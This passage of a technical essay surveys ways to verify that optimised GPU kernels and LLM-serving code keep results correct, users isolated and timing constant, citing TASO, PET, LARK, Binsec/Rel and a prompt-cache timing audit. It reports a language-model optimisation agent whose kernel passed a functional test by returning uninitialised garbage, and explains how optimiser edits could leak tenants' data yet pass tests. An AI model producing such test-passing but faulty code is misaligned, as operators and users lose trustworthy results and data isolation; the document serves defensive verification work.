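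OptiGPU's finished kernel comes with a proof that it computes the right result, never deadlocks and has no data races. (A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes.) Kuiper, another verification system that de Castelnau discusses, requires the programmer to verify the optimised kernel directly, which can contain many layers of tiled loops, each needing its own annotation. In OptiGPU, most of the proof comes from the simple program, where it is much easier to write.

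De Castelnau tried OptiGPU on a matrix transpose and on a tree-based sum, in which threads add pairs of elements, then pairs of the resulting sums, until one number is left. In both cases it produced code that uses the same techniques as hand-written kernels. Plain dependence analysis would reject the change from a running total to a tree-based sum, because each addition in a running total depends on the one before. A proof about the total can allow the change, provided its rules let additions happen in a different order.

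OptiGPU covers much less than an optimiser for a language-model server would need. It doesn't support atomic instructions, asynchronous instructions or tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices fastest. All loops must finish, so it cannot describe the main loop of a server that runs indefinitely. De Castelnau also takes the GPU reasoning rules as axioms and leaves proving them sound to future work. A person wrote the scripts in both case studies, but a language model could write them without weakening the guarantee, since the check doesn't depend on who wrote the script.

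### What a closed set of tensor rewrites costs

Optimisers for neural networks can also work at a higher level than loops. They treat a network as a graph whose nodes are operations on tensors (numeric arrays of any dimension) and replace small parts of the graph with equivalent parts that run faster. For example, (*A* × *B*) × *C* equals *A* × (*B* × *C*) for any matrices. If *A* and *B* are 1,000 by 1,000 and *C* is a single column of 1,000 numbers, the left-hand side takes about a billion multiplications and the right-hand side takes two million.

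Engineers used to write these replacement rules by hand. Jia, Padon and colleagues (2019) report in *TASO* that the TensorFlow library had 155 of them in about 53,000 lines of code, and that bugs in such rules can produce incorrect graphs. TASO generates the rules automatically. It builds every graph of up to four operations from a list of about a dozen, runs them all on random inputs, and pairs up graphs that give the same outputs. After it removed redundant pairs, 743 rules were left, and a theorem prover derived all of them from 43 hand-written properties, such as the fact that matrix multiplication is associative. The proofs depend on those properties being true, so Jia and colleagues tested them separately on all tensors of up to four elements in each of four dimensions. Their checks exposed several mistakes during development.

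One of TASO's examples shows why the induction needs the condition attached to each transformation. A proven rule merges two multiplications that share the matrix *A* into one larger multiplication. In a network that computes *A* × relu(*A* × *B*), both multiplications use *A*, but the second depends on the output of the first, so the merged multiplication would need its own result as an input. Applying the rule here gives a graph that cannot run, even though the rule is correct. TASO therefore checks every new graph for cycles.

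TASO matched the best existing software on ResNet-50, an image classifier that engineers had already optimised heavily. It ran four newer networks 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast as the best alternative when using NVIDIA's standard library for the individual operations. So a closed set of proven rules could beat the hand-written rules of the time, but the result does not show how much faster the networks would have run under looser rules.

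*PET* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) considers rewrites that give wrong values in part of the output, as well as fully correct ones, and then repairs the wrong part. For example, GPUs process wide images more efficiently, so PET can join two images side by side and run one convolution over both. A convolution slides a small filter across an image, so near the seam the filter covers pixels from both images and gives wrong values. PET locates the affected strip and adds a small kernel that recomputes it from the original images.

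To find the wrong values, PET divides the output into regions where every element follows the same formula. Wang and colleagues prove that, in an output with *m* dimensions, checking *m* + 1 positions settles the matter for a whole region. PET checks each position with random integers, calculating modulo the prime *p* = 2³¹ − 1. If two programs with *n* input tensors differ at a position, all of *t* random tests miss the difference with a probability of at most

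(*n*/*p*)ᵗ.

For two inputs and two tests, the chance that a faulty rewrite passes is less than 10⁻¹⁸. Even a search that submitted a billion faulty rewrites would have less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of having any accepted. PET's check is therefore not strictly sound, but the chance of error is too small to matter in practice. The check assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't account for rounding.

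Five networks optimised by PET ran between 1.00 and 2.51 times as fast as they did with the best of four existing optimisers, including TASO. When Wang and colleagues limited PET to rewrites that are correct everywhere, its gains were about the same as TASO's. Requiring every rewrite to be correct without repair therefore made no difference to speed in one case and slowed the network by a factor of up to about 2.5 in another. The repaired rewrites still form a transformation class, because PET accepts a rewrite only together with its correction, and the induction applies to the pair.

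TASO missed some of the available speed because of its search, not its rules. A later optimiser, Tensat, improved on TASO's results by using the rules TASO had generated with a different search, according to *Optimizing Tensor Computation Graphs with Equality Saturation and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024). TASO tries one replacement after another, while Tensat keeps all equivalent versions of a graph together and chooses among them at the end. *Optimus* (2026) still lists inefficient search among the main weaknesses of such optimisers, so a better search could recover some speed without loosening any rule.

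New ideas also take longer to reach an optimiser limited to a closed set of transformations. TASO's list of operations doesn't include softmax, so TASO could never have discovered FlashAttention, which merges softmax with the matrix multiplications around it. PET needed new theorems before it could use its repaired rewrites, and *EINNET* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the range again by deriving rewrites from the algebra behind each operation. A language model that writes code directly can try an idea the same day. The speed gained from this freedom depends on the model, and recent work on unrestricted agents reports large speedups.

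### Guarantees about results

In all four systems, the property *P* concerns what the code computes, which already rules out some failures of isolation. For example, a kernel that returns another tenant's leftover data cannot be proved to compute the right function of its inputs, because the leftover data isn't one of those inputs. Similarly, if the images PET joins belonged to two customers, an uncorrected convolution would let one customer's pixels affect the other's result near the seam, and PET's correction prevents this.

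None of the four systems limits how running time may depend on the data. In the access-key comparison, stopping at the first wrong character gives the same answer as checking every character, so a rule that allows early stopping preserves the result but introduces the timing leak. Ordinary compilers have broken constant-time code with optimisations that also preserved results.

The prefix cache has the same weakness, because another tenant's entry gives the same answer as a fresh computation. Suppose the transformation class includes the rule "reuse a stored result if the inputs are the same". Two tenants who send the same text meet that condition, so the optimiser can remove the tenant from the lookup key in one legal step. By induction, every answer from the resulting server is correct, but tenant B's time to first token depends on what tenant A has sent. To rule this out, *P* would have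 to cover everything B can observe, including time, and the developers would have to prove again that every rule in the class preserves this stronger property.

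## Checking isolation after unrestricted edits

A check on finished code does not depend on how the optimiser produced it. To trust a transformation class, developers need a proof for every rule in it, and to trust a file list, an engineer has to know which code isolation depends on. A sound property check needs one argument, about the check itself:

for every program *p*, if the check accepts *p*, then *p* has the property.

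The optimiser can then use any method that makes the code faster, such as merging kernels in a way that no compiler rule covers or writing GPU assembly directly. As with a transformation class, a longer search doesn't make a faulty candidate more likely to get through. The operator needs to run the check only on the fastest candidates that passed the functional tests, so a slow check is acceptable. The check also works on code from human engineers and compilers, whose mistakes can break isolation too.

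No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program preserves isolation, so a sound check must reject some safe code, and the operator loses the speedup from that code. The total loss depends on how often the check rejects safe code, which varies widely among current tools.

### A label for each user in a batch

GPUs process requests more efficiently in groups, so a serving system collects several users' prompts into a batch, runs the model once, and splits up the output. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's prompt, but batching does not guarantee this. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, present the Batch Isolation Checker, which tries to prove that a given model keeps users' data separate. They were worried about models that someone had tampered with before sharing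 them, but the checker examines only what the model computes, so it also finds accidental leaks.

The checker reads the model as a graph of tensor operations in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. It gives every number in the input a label for the user it came from, and keeps these labels in a second set of tensors with the same shapes as the originals. The model's weights belong to no user, so they get a neutral label. The labels then pass through the graph one operator at a time, and each operator has a rule for its outputs:

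- ReLU and other operators that change each number separately leave the labels as they are.
- Addition combines the labels of the two numbers.
- Matrix multiplication and convolution combine the labels of all the numbers that contribute to an output.
- Reshaping a tensor moves the labels in the same way as the numbers.

Operators that select elements by position need their own rules. The checker also flags random values, because a later operator could use one as a position and select any element.

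At the end, the checker compares the labels on each part of the output with the expected labels. The second user's part should carry only label 2. If every part matches, the model is isolated. Otherwise, the checker reports a possible leak.

In a large batch, any combination of users could affect any number, so storing the full set of labels for each number would take a lot of memory. But the checker only needs to know whether a number depends on no user, one user or several, so it stores just the smallest and the largest label. A number from user 3 starts as (3, 3). Combining (*a*, *b*) with (*c*, *d*) gives

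(min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*)).

Combining two numbers from user 3 gives (3, 3) again, while combining a number from user 3 with one from user 7 gives (3, 7). Adding a number from user 5 leaves (3, 7) unchanged, so the label doesn't record user 5 but still shows that several users' data have mixed. The neutral label, (+∞, −∞), doesn't change any label it is combined with. Later operators can never raise the first entry or lower the second, so they can't turn a mixed label back into a single-user one.

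Noninterference is hard to test because it is a rule about pairs of runs. Labels don't depend on what the prompts contain, so one pass through the graph covers every possible pair. This method gives some false alarms. If a model adds B's number to A's and then subtracts it again, the result doesn't depend on B, but it still carries both labels.

### One quantisation scale for everyone

Dynamic quantisation speeds up a model by storing numbers as 8-bit integers. As it runs, the model finds the range of the current values and divides that range into 255 equal steps. The size of a step is called the scale, and the model stores each value as a whole number of steps. (The format also stores an offset, the zero point, which this example leaves out.)

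Suppose user A's values lie between −1 and 1, user B's lie between −8 and 8, and the model computes one scale for the whole batch. The stored version of A's value 0.30 then depends on whether B is in the batch:

| Batch | Scale | Steps stored for 0.30 | Value after conversion back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 | 38 | 0.298 |
| A and B | 16/255 ≈ 0.0627 | 5 | 0.314 |

B's data has changed A's number by about 0.016, so noninterference fails. A functional test could easily accept both values. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 would reject even the first value, which is 0.002 away from 0.30, so anyone who tests quantised code has to loosen the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.02 accepts both. A test that draws all its inputs from one distribution would also rarely put such different ranges in the same batch.

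If the original code computes a separate scale for each user, an optimiser could introduce this leak by replacing those scales with a shared one, because that leaves fewer numbers to store and pass to the next kernel.

The label check detects the change without needing a numerical tolerance. Suppose A has label 1 and B has label 2. The scale depends on the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so its label is (1, 2). The model divides every value by the scale, so every stored value also gets the label (1, 2). A's part of the output should have the label (1, 1), but the checker finds (1, 2) and reports a leak. If each user has a separate scale, each user's values keep only that user's label.

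Küchler and colleagues found this leak in published models. They selected 1,680 files, mostly in reduced-precision formats, from 519 repositories of ONNX models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The checker proved 361 of the files isolated and found leaks in 269. All the leaks came from one standard ONNX operator, which computes a single quantisation range for the whole batch. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check, and each file needs checking only once.

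The leak may be hard to exploit, and because of the choice of formats, 269 out of 1,680 is not a rate for models in general. But the result is good evidence for checking finished code, because the leak was unintended and an engineer listing isolation-critical files would probably not have thought of a number-format operator. Earlier researchers had found another unintended path for leaks in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In some of these models, the choice of parts depends on the other requests in the batch.

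The other 1,050 files got no verdict. To get one, a file had to pass ONNX's validity check, use batching in a way the checker could identify, have tensor sizes the checker could compute in advance, and contain only operators that have a labelling rule. Anyone who required a proof before serving a model in batches would have rejected nearly four in five of the files, even though the checker found no evidence of a leak in most of them.

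A successful proof covers only one set of input sizes, so the operator has to repeat it for every size the server uses. It doesn't cover timing, and it holds only if the server handles stored results correctly between steps. An edit that removes the tenant from the prefix-cache key would pass the check, because the cache is outside the graph.

Finally, the proof assumes that the compiler turns the graph into correct GPU code. This is a large assumption when an optimiser rewrites the kernels, because the labelling rule for matrix multiplication describes what a correct multiplication does. A rewritten kernel could read the wrong memory without changing the graph.

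### Data left in GPU memory

A kernel can read the wrong memory in two ways. An out-of-bounds read goes past the end of an array. An uninitialised read takes a value from a location the kernel hasn't written to yet, so it gets whatever an earlier program left there. Both can bring another user's data into a computation, and GPU languages such as CUDA don't normally check for them while a kernel runs.

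*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read data another had left in local memory, which CUDA programmers call shared memory. One AMD graphics card leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a kernel. For a language model with seven billion parameters, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and some of the other vendors had released fixes for certain devices by the time of the report.

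The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU, and a customer who can only send prompts can't do that. On a model server, the more direct danger is that an optimised kernel itself reads leftover data and returns it in someone's answer.

For GPUs without a fix, Trail of Bits advises developers to overwrite local memory with zeros at the end of each kernel. But a compiler may delete those writes because the kernel never reads the zeros, so developers also have to mark the memory to prevent this optimisation. A code optimiser could delete the writes for the same reason, and it can remove the marking too. This makes the kernel faster without changing its outputs, so comparing outputs wouldn't reveal the change. Checking what the kernel reads wouldn't reveal it either, because the danger comes from the data the kernel leaves in local memory.

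Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes an uninitialised read in a kernel that the company's language-model optimisation agent wrote for AMD's MI300X GPU in January 2026. The kernel combined a matrix multiplication, a dropout step and a softmax, and appeared to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch. It requested 65,792 bytes of fast memory, 256 more than the hardware allows for one group of threads, but the version of AMD's software in use launched it anyway. The kernel then read and wrote uninitialised memory through two small arrays and returned garbage after 0.020 ms.

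The garbage passed the functional test because the correct outputs were around 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001. Zeros pass KernelBench's softmax task for the same reason. Wafer's engineers noticed the problem only because the kernel was implausibly fast, and it passed again when they retested it with their existing defences. They then added a check that runs each kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match to the last bit. Leftover values change from run to run, so this check catches the faulty kernel.

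Repeating the run this way is a small test of noninterference. It keeps the input fixed and lets the leftover memory vary, as an isolation test keeps B's prompt fixed and varies A's. But a faulty kernel passes if the memory happens to hold the same values each time. A harness could reduce that risk by filling the memory with different values before each run, but it could not try every possible value. The check can also reject harmless kernels whose threads add numbers in a varying order.

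### Proofs about individual kernels

Covering every input and every leftover value takes a proof, and several recent tools can produce one for a kernel that a language model wrote. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, which compares an optimised kernel with a simple reference version. Volta runs both with symbols in place of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula, and then decides whether the two formulas are equal. For a softmax, the reference produces

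*e*^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*x*ⱼ).

A faster kernel might subtract the largest input *M* from every term first, as FlashAttention does:

*e*^(*x*ᵢ − *M*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*x*ⱼ − *M*).

The factor *e*^(−*M*) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the two formulas agree for all inputs. Volta also looks for data races and deadlocks. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if it finds neither, every order in which the GPU might run the threads gives the same result. Volta works on PTX, NVIDIA's assembly language, and doesn't require information about where the kernel came from. Each kernel in their evaluation, which included convolutions and several kinds of attention, took less than three minutes to check.

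Volta can do this automatically because it accepts only kernels with fixed tensor sizes, whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data. This excludes sorting kernels, for example. Another way to automate the work is to have a language model write the proof, as *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) does for CUDA kernels. The model adds annotations stating which memory locations each thread may read or write, and an existing verifier, VerCors, checks them against the code. Each location has a total permission of 1, which the threads share. A thread needs the whole permission to write but only a fraction to read, so no thread can write to a location while another is using it.

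ProofWright proved 74 of 100 KernelBench kernels free of illegal memory accesses and data races, in about three minutes each. The language model failed to find suitable annotations for 9 of the others. The remaining 17 failed because the underlying solver is unstable and can reject correct code after an irrelevant change. An operator who required a proof would have lost any speedup in those 26 kernels.

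Testing can miss errors. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a kernel written by GPT-4.1 with a data race that occurs only when the input length is not a multiple of four. The kernel passed repeated tests, and NVIDIA's checking tool did not detect the race.

Memory and thread safety still leave open whether the kernel computes the right thing, which ProofWright could prove for only 14 of the 100 kernels. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, aim for that stronger result. Their system has language models write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Let *S*(*x*) be the result of the PyTorch reference on input *x*, and let σ be the state of the GPU's memory before the kernel starts. LARK proves that

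for every *x*, and every σ that contains *x*, the kernel finishes without a fault and outputs *S*(*x*).

The proof allows σ to contain any leftover data, so it shows that none of this data affects the output. Reading an undefined value also counts as a fault. Wafer's repeated runs check this property in a sample of cases, while LARK covers every case within its model of the GPU.

LARK verified nine of ten kernels adapted from vLLM and other open-source projects, and found a data race in the tenth. The race was harmless because the kernel discards the value it reads, but LARK rejects all races. Zhang and colleagues also made 42 kernels with one deliberate mistake each, and LARK rejected every one. Verifying each of the nine kernels took between 62 and 529 million input tokens, so an operator would use LARK on a finished kernel and not on every candidate in a search.

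A failed proof can both block an edit and help the optimiser correct it. In one matrix multiplication of about 300 lines, LARK traced a race to a single missing barrier. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, return the errors to the model that wrote the kernel and give it up to five attempts. Their system uses VerCors to check memory and thread safety, and Lean to prove that the kernel matches its reference in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

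On 30 KernelBench problems, Claude Opus 5 proved that its kernels matched the reference for all 30, proved safety for 23, and proved both for 22. GPT-5.6 Terra proved the match for 18, safety for 23 (not exactly the same 23), and both for 11. A model that is better at matching the reference may therefore be no better at proving safety. Most of the safety failures were in matrix multiplications, where correct annotations are hardest to write.

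Each of these proofs leaves something out:

| Tool | What the proof shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Same results as the reference in exact arithmetic, no races or deadlocks | Whether addresses are valid; in the evaluation, all groups of threads except the first |
| ProofWright, for most kernels | No illegal memory accesses, no races | What the kernel computes; callers that break conditions the model inferred, such as a minimum array size |
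| LARK | Same results as the reference in exact arithmetic, whatever was in memory before | Rounding and quantisation; writes outside the kernel's own arrays |
| Browne and colleagues | Same results as the reference in 32-bit arithmetic, no illegal accesses or races | Mistakes in translating the parallel kernel into the sequential code that Lean examines |

### Correct kernels that still mix users' data

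None of these proofs establishes isolation, because none of them distinguishes one user's data from another's. A memory-safe kernel stays inside the arrays it may use, but a server can keep a whole batch in one array, with a row for each user. Suppose each row has 1,022 numbers and an optimised kernel adds them up in groups of four. The 256 groups it needs cover 1,024 numbers, so the last group includes the first two numbers of the next user's row. If the kernel checks the bounds of the array but not of the row, every read is legal. No thread writes to the input, so there is no race either. In one of ProofWright's examples, the model's annotations for a matrix multiplication let every thread read all of both inputs. That suits a matrix multiplication, but the same permission in the summing kernel would allow this mistake.

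Trying to prove that the kernel matches its reference would reveal the mistake, because the sums are wrong. A kernel that matches its reference also keeps users isolated if the reference does. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be what user B receives from the reference when A sends *a* and B sends *b*, and let *K*(*a*, *b*) be what B receives from the optimised code. If *K* and *S* agree on all inputs, and *S* doesn't depend on *a*, then *K* doesn't depend on *a* either. The Batch Isolation Checker could prove that the model's graph is isolated, and LARK could prove that each optimised kernel matches the operators it replaces. Together, these proofs would show that the optimised kernels don't mix users' values in exact arithmetic, provided that the server passes them the right data. However, if the reference computes one quantisation scale for the whole batch, it leaks information between users, and so does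 a kernel that matches it.

Agreement within a tolerance gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose *S* is isolated and every output of *K* is within ε of the output of *S*. Since *S*(*a*, *b*) = *S*(*a*′, *b*),

|*K*(*a*, *b*) − *K*(*a*′, *b*)| ≤ |*K*(*a*, *b*) − *S*(*a*, *b*)| + |*S*(*a*′, *b*) − *K*(*a*′, *b*)| ≤ 2ε.

A's data can therefore still change B's result by up to 2ε. A faulty or malicious kernel could leak information about A through the last digits of B's result and still pass every functional test.

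LARK's guarantee doesn't rule out a kernel that computes user A's result correctly but also copies A's data into memory belonging to user B. A memory-safety proof would rule this out if B's memory is outside the arrays that the kernel may use. If both users' data are in one array, the annotations would have to specify which rows belong to each user.

Even a correct kernel processes the wrong user's data if the server gives it the wrong address. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with vLLM. Two users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, and both received an answer that began "Hello, Alice!" The kernels worked as designed, but the server, which the researchers had deliberately compromised, gave them Alice's stored results for both requests. An optimiser that rewrites the code for managing stored results could cause the same mix-up by accident.

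The GIFT system enforces isolation while the server runs. It first works out how data can move from each kernel's inputs to its outputs. A small trusted program then launches the kernels, records which user owns each region of GPU memory, and prevents any operation that would mix two users' data. The rest of the serving software handles only encrypted prompts and answers, so an optimiser could rewrite that software freely and anything the software leaked would still be encrypted. GIFT should also stop the prefix-cache edit, because answering tenant B's prompt from tenant A's stored results combines data from two owners.

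GIFT reduced the number of requests the server could handle by at most 5 per cent. A version that also protects prompts from the cloud provider reduced it by up to 10.7 per cent. Because GIFT acts at run time, it covers the addresses the server actually passes to a kernel, which a proof about the kernel alone cannot do. But every rewritten kernel needs a new analysis, and the protection works only if the optimiser cannot edit the trusted program, which is about 5,600 lines of code. Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, so a timing leak would need a separate check.

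## Checking timing after unrestricted edits

Engineers can check finished code for timing leaks by proof or by measurement. A proof shows that a program's branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets. It can cover every possible secret, but only the causes of delay that its model of the processor includes. A measurement compares real running times for different secrets. It reflects every cause of delay on the machine, but it also includes a lot of noise and covers only the secrets tested.

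### Constant-time code as a rule about two runs

Let *p* be a program's public input and *s* its secret input. Let *L*(*p*, *s*) be the list of every branch the program takes and every memory address it reads or writes, in order. The program is constant-time if

*L*(*p*, *s*) = *L*(*p*, *s*′) for all *p*, *s* and *s*′.

This is the noninterference equation with *L* in place of what an outsider observes. *L* includes branches because they decide which instructions run, and memory addresses because a processor reads recently used memory faster than other memory. The definition does not include time, so a constant-time program may still take longer when its public input is longer or the machine is busy.

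An attacker might send the guess 4471 to the access-key comparison. Code that stops at the first wrong character stops at the third character if the true key is 4417, and at the second if it is 4917. The same guess produces different lists of branches for different keys, so the code is not constant-time. A constant-time version compares all four characters, records any difference in a running value, and checks that value only at the end. Its branches and addresses are the same for every key of that length.

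### Following two executions together

Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2022), in *Binsec/Rel*, present a tool that checks this equation on compiled programs for x86 and ARM processors. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of input values, as Volta does for GPU kernels. Here is a small example in which `y` is public and `x` is secret:

```
if (y != 0) return 0;
return tab[x];
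```

The tool follows two executions at once. Both have the same public input, so one symbol λ stands for `y` in both. The secret may differ, so `x` becomes a pair of symbols, β in one execution and β′ in the other. The branch in the first line depends only on λ, so it must go the same way in both executions. The address in the second line depends on β in one execution and β′ in the other. The tool uses a solver to check whether those addresses can differ, and the solver finds an example, such as `x` = 0 and `x` = 1. If the tool explores every path and the solver never finds such an example, the program is constant-time.

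Machine code makes this harder because most values pass through memory, which the tool represents as one large array. Once the program stores `x`, the two executions have different arrays. When it later loads `y`, the result is also represented as a pair, and the solver has to confirm that both halves are equal. Binsec/Rel avoids most of these checks by searching the earlier writes for the value last stored at the address, which recovers the single symbol λ. On Daniel and colleagues' test programs, this and two smaller improvements raised the speed from about 6 instructions per second to more than 6,000. The older methods could not finish one elliptic-curve program within an hour, while Binsec/Rel proved it constant-time in less than 20 minutes.

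Daniel and colleagues tested Binsec/Rel on 338 samples of cryptographic code. It proved 296 of them constant-time and found violations in the other 42. Those 42 came from studies of known leaks, so the result doesn't measure how often cryptographic code fails. But three functions among the 42 had passed earlier checks. Researchers had inspected the machine code of one by hand, and an automated tool had verified the other two in an intermediate form, before the compiler produced machine code.

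### The same source under 4,148 configurations

Daniel and colleagues also tested whether constant-time source code stays constant-time after compilation. They compiled small programs with several versions of the widely used C compilers Clang and GCC, varying the processor type and optimisation level, for a total of 4,148 configurations.

Clang was more likely to break constant-time code at higher optimisation levels. GCC tended to break it less at higher levels, because its optimisations often replace branches with branchless instructions. GCC's highest level kept the code constant-time in every example, and it sometimes produced constant-time machine code from source that wasn't constant-time. With optimisation turned off, GCC broke two sorting functions.

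Removing a branch can also create a leak. In one case, Clang replaced a branch that depended on a secret with a branch-free instruction that used the secret to choose between two addresses. The program then read memory at the chosen address, which could reveal the secret.

Daniel and colleagues conclude that switching particular optimisations on or off does not reliably keep code constant-time. A timing check on a code optimiser's output therefore has to run on the machine code that the operator will deploy. A proof about the source, or about the output of an earlier version of the compiler, may not hold for that code.

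The same method can check that a program erases secrets from memory if *L* includes the values still in memory when the program ends. Daniel and colleagues tested 1,156 compiled programs and found that every version of Clang and GCC they tried deleted a plain loop that writes zeros at the two highest optimisation levels. A GPU version of this check could catch an optimiser that stops a kernel from clearing its local memory.

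### Delays outside the model

Some instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. Division can take longer for large numbers, so a program that divides a secret may leak the secret's size while *L* stays the same. Daniel and colleagues' framework allows for this by adding operand sizes to *L*, but using it this way requires knowing which instructions vary in timing on the processor. Ledger Donjon (2024), the security team of a company that makes hardware wallets, describes a Binsec plug-in that checks the same property as "perfectly sound", on the assumption that no instruction's duration depends on its operands.

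The model also assumes that the processor runs one instruction after another. Real processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions on that path, and a wrong prediction can leave traces of a secret in the cache. Researchers have since extended the technique to cover this behaviour.

Binsec/Rel also does not support floating-point instructions, multiple threads or memory allocated at run time. It unrolls loops, so it can prove a program constant-time only if the loops have a fixed maximum number of iterations, which usually means fixing the input size. These restrictions suit cryptographic routines, but a language-model server does not meet any of them.

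The prefix cache would be a problem even for a tool without these limits. Suppose tenant A's prompts are secret and tenant B's are public. If the optimiser has removed the tenant from the lookup key, whether B's lookup takes the hit or the miss branch depends on A's prompts, and the check correctly rejects the code. But it might well reject the original code too. If both tenants' entries are in one table, the addresses that B's lookup reads can depend on what A has stored, even when B can never get a hit on A's entries. To pass the check, the operator would have to give each tenant a separate table. The cache's timing therefore needs to be measured, although the access-key comparison is a good candidate for a proof.

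### Counting instructions

The tool in *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) runs the compiled code on many secret inputs and counts the instructions executed in each of 13 classes, such as integer loads or slow arithmetic. It reports a violation if any count differs between two secrets. This avoids the need to model the program or rely on a noisy clock.

One build of a password check that stops early executed 242 loads when the guess was right and 153 when it was wrong. A version that compares every character executed 259 in both cases. The tool gave the expected verdict on all 22 examples and took at most five runs to expose a violation.

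However, equal instruction counts are weak evidence of safety. The expression `tab[x]` takes the same number of loads whatever `x` is, so counting instructions would not reveal the leak that Binsec/Rel finds there. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't cover cache effects. They also assume that operand size doesn't affect running time on x86 and ARM processors, whereas Daniel and colleagues treat division as a possible exception.

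### Two samples of running times

The standard way to measure a timing leak is to collect two samples of running times and test whether they differ. Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede introduced a small tool for this, dudect, in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (2017). In the usual design, which Trail of Bits describes, one group of runs always gets the same input and the other gets a new random input each time. The tool picks the group for each run at random, so that a gradual change in the machine's speed affects both groups equally. It then computes Welch's *t*,

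*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂),

where *m* is a group's mean time, *v* its variance and *n* its number of runs. With large groups and no leak, *t* falls between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time. When Reparaz and colleagues timed a password comparison built on a standard C function, 370,000 measurements gave a *t* of 1,271.

This method needs no model of the processor, and it works equally well for a division instruction, a GPU kernel or a whole server, as long as someone can run and time it. But dudect offers no guarantee, as the research group CRoCS MUNI at Masaryk University notes in its catalogue of such tools. If a secret determines which of two branches runs and both take equally long, the test detects no difference, although the branches may take different times on another processor.

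### An audit of 17 commercial providers

The same approach works on a server whose code the tester cannot see. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 to find out which cached prompts and which shared the cache between customers.

The test compares two procedures. In the first, a victim account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an attacker account then sends a prompt that begins with the first 4,750 of those letters. In the second, the attacker sends a random prompt that nobody has sent before. Each request allows only one token of output, so the response time is the time to first token. If nothing the victim sends affects the attacker's response times, they have the same distribution in both procedures. This is a noninterference test with the victim as tenant A and the attacker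 as tenant B.

Gu and colleagues collected 250 times from each procedure in random order and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of requests answered within time *t*. The test uses the largest gap between the two curves,

*D* = maxₜ [*F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*)],

and doesn't assume that the times follow a normal distribution. They reported caching only if a gap that large had a chance of less than 10⁻⁸ of arising without it. With 250 times in each group, *D* has to be at least about 0.27 to meet that standard.

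Gu and colleagues first looked for caching within one account, then between accounts in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated customers. Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. A single request from the victim was enough to detect caching in most of the models where they found it. For the embedding model that OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure both offered, the victim had to send the prompt 25 times, perhaps because each provider spread requests over several servers with separate caches. A test with 25 victim requests cost less than nine dollars on the chat models. At least five providers made changes after the team told them about the results.

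The audit also missed DeepSeek's cache. Gu and colleagues knew they had produced cache hits because DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens read from the cache, but the times for hits and misses did not differ significantly. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, so nobody's prompts were at risk. But if an optimiser had made the cache shared between users, the same timing test would not have detected it.

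A threshold of 10⁻⁸ suits researchers who are about to name companies in public, because it makes false accusations very unlikely. An operator checking an optimiser's code has more to lose from missing a leak than from rejecting a safe candidate, so they should choose a less strict threshold or collect more samples.

### How many requests the tenant-key check needs

The number of samples depends on how large the difference is compared with the noise. Let

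*d* = (mean miss time − mean hit time) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the times within each group. Suppose the operator accepts a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a safe candidate and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a leaky one. For roughly normal times, the number of samples needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection.

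In the tenant-key example, a miss takes 400 ms and a hit takes 100 ms, a difference of 300 ms. If the times have a standard deviation of 150 ms, *d* is 2 and the formula gives 4 samples per group, though it slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are that small. If heavy traffic raises the standard deviation to 1,500 ms, *d* falls to 0.2 and the check needs 400 samples per group.

Suppose the harness takes 50 samples per group because that was ample on a quiet server. At a *d* of 0.2, it has about a 17 per cent chance of detecting the missing tenant. If the optimiser submits two candidates with the same leak, and the check's errors are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one passes.

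A pass in these conditions is weak evidence that there is no leak. With 50 samples per group and a standard deviation of 1,500 ms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 590 ms either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would be compatible with the full 300 ms leak. A better rule is to accept a candidate only if the whole interval lies within a limit the operator set in advance, such as 10 ms. *tacet*, a newer timing test for Rust programs, lets the user specify the kind of attacker to consider and can return "inconclusive" instead of a pass.

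The formula is only a guide, because network delays don't usually follow a normal distribution. In slides for a 2012 conference talk, Schinzel warned that this makes standard tests work badly on them. Measuring request times on the server avoids much of the problem.

### What a patient outsider can do

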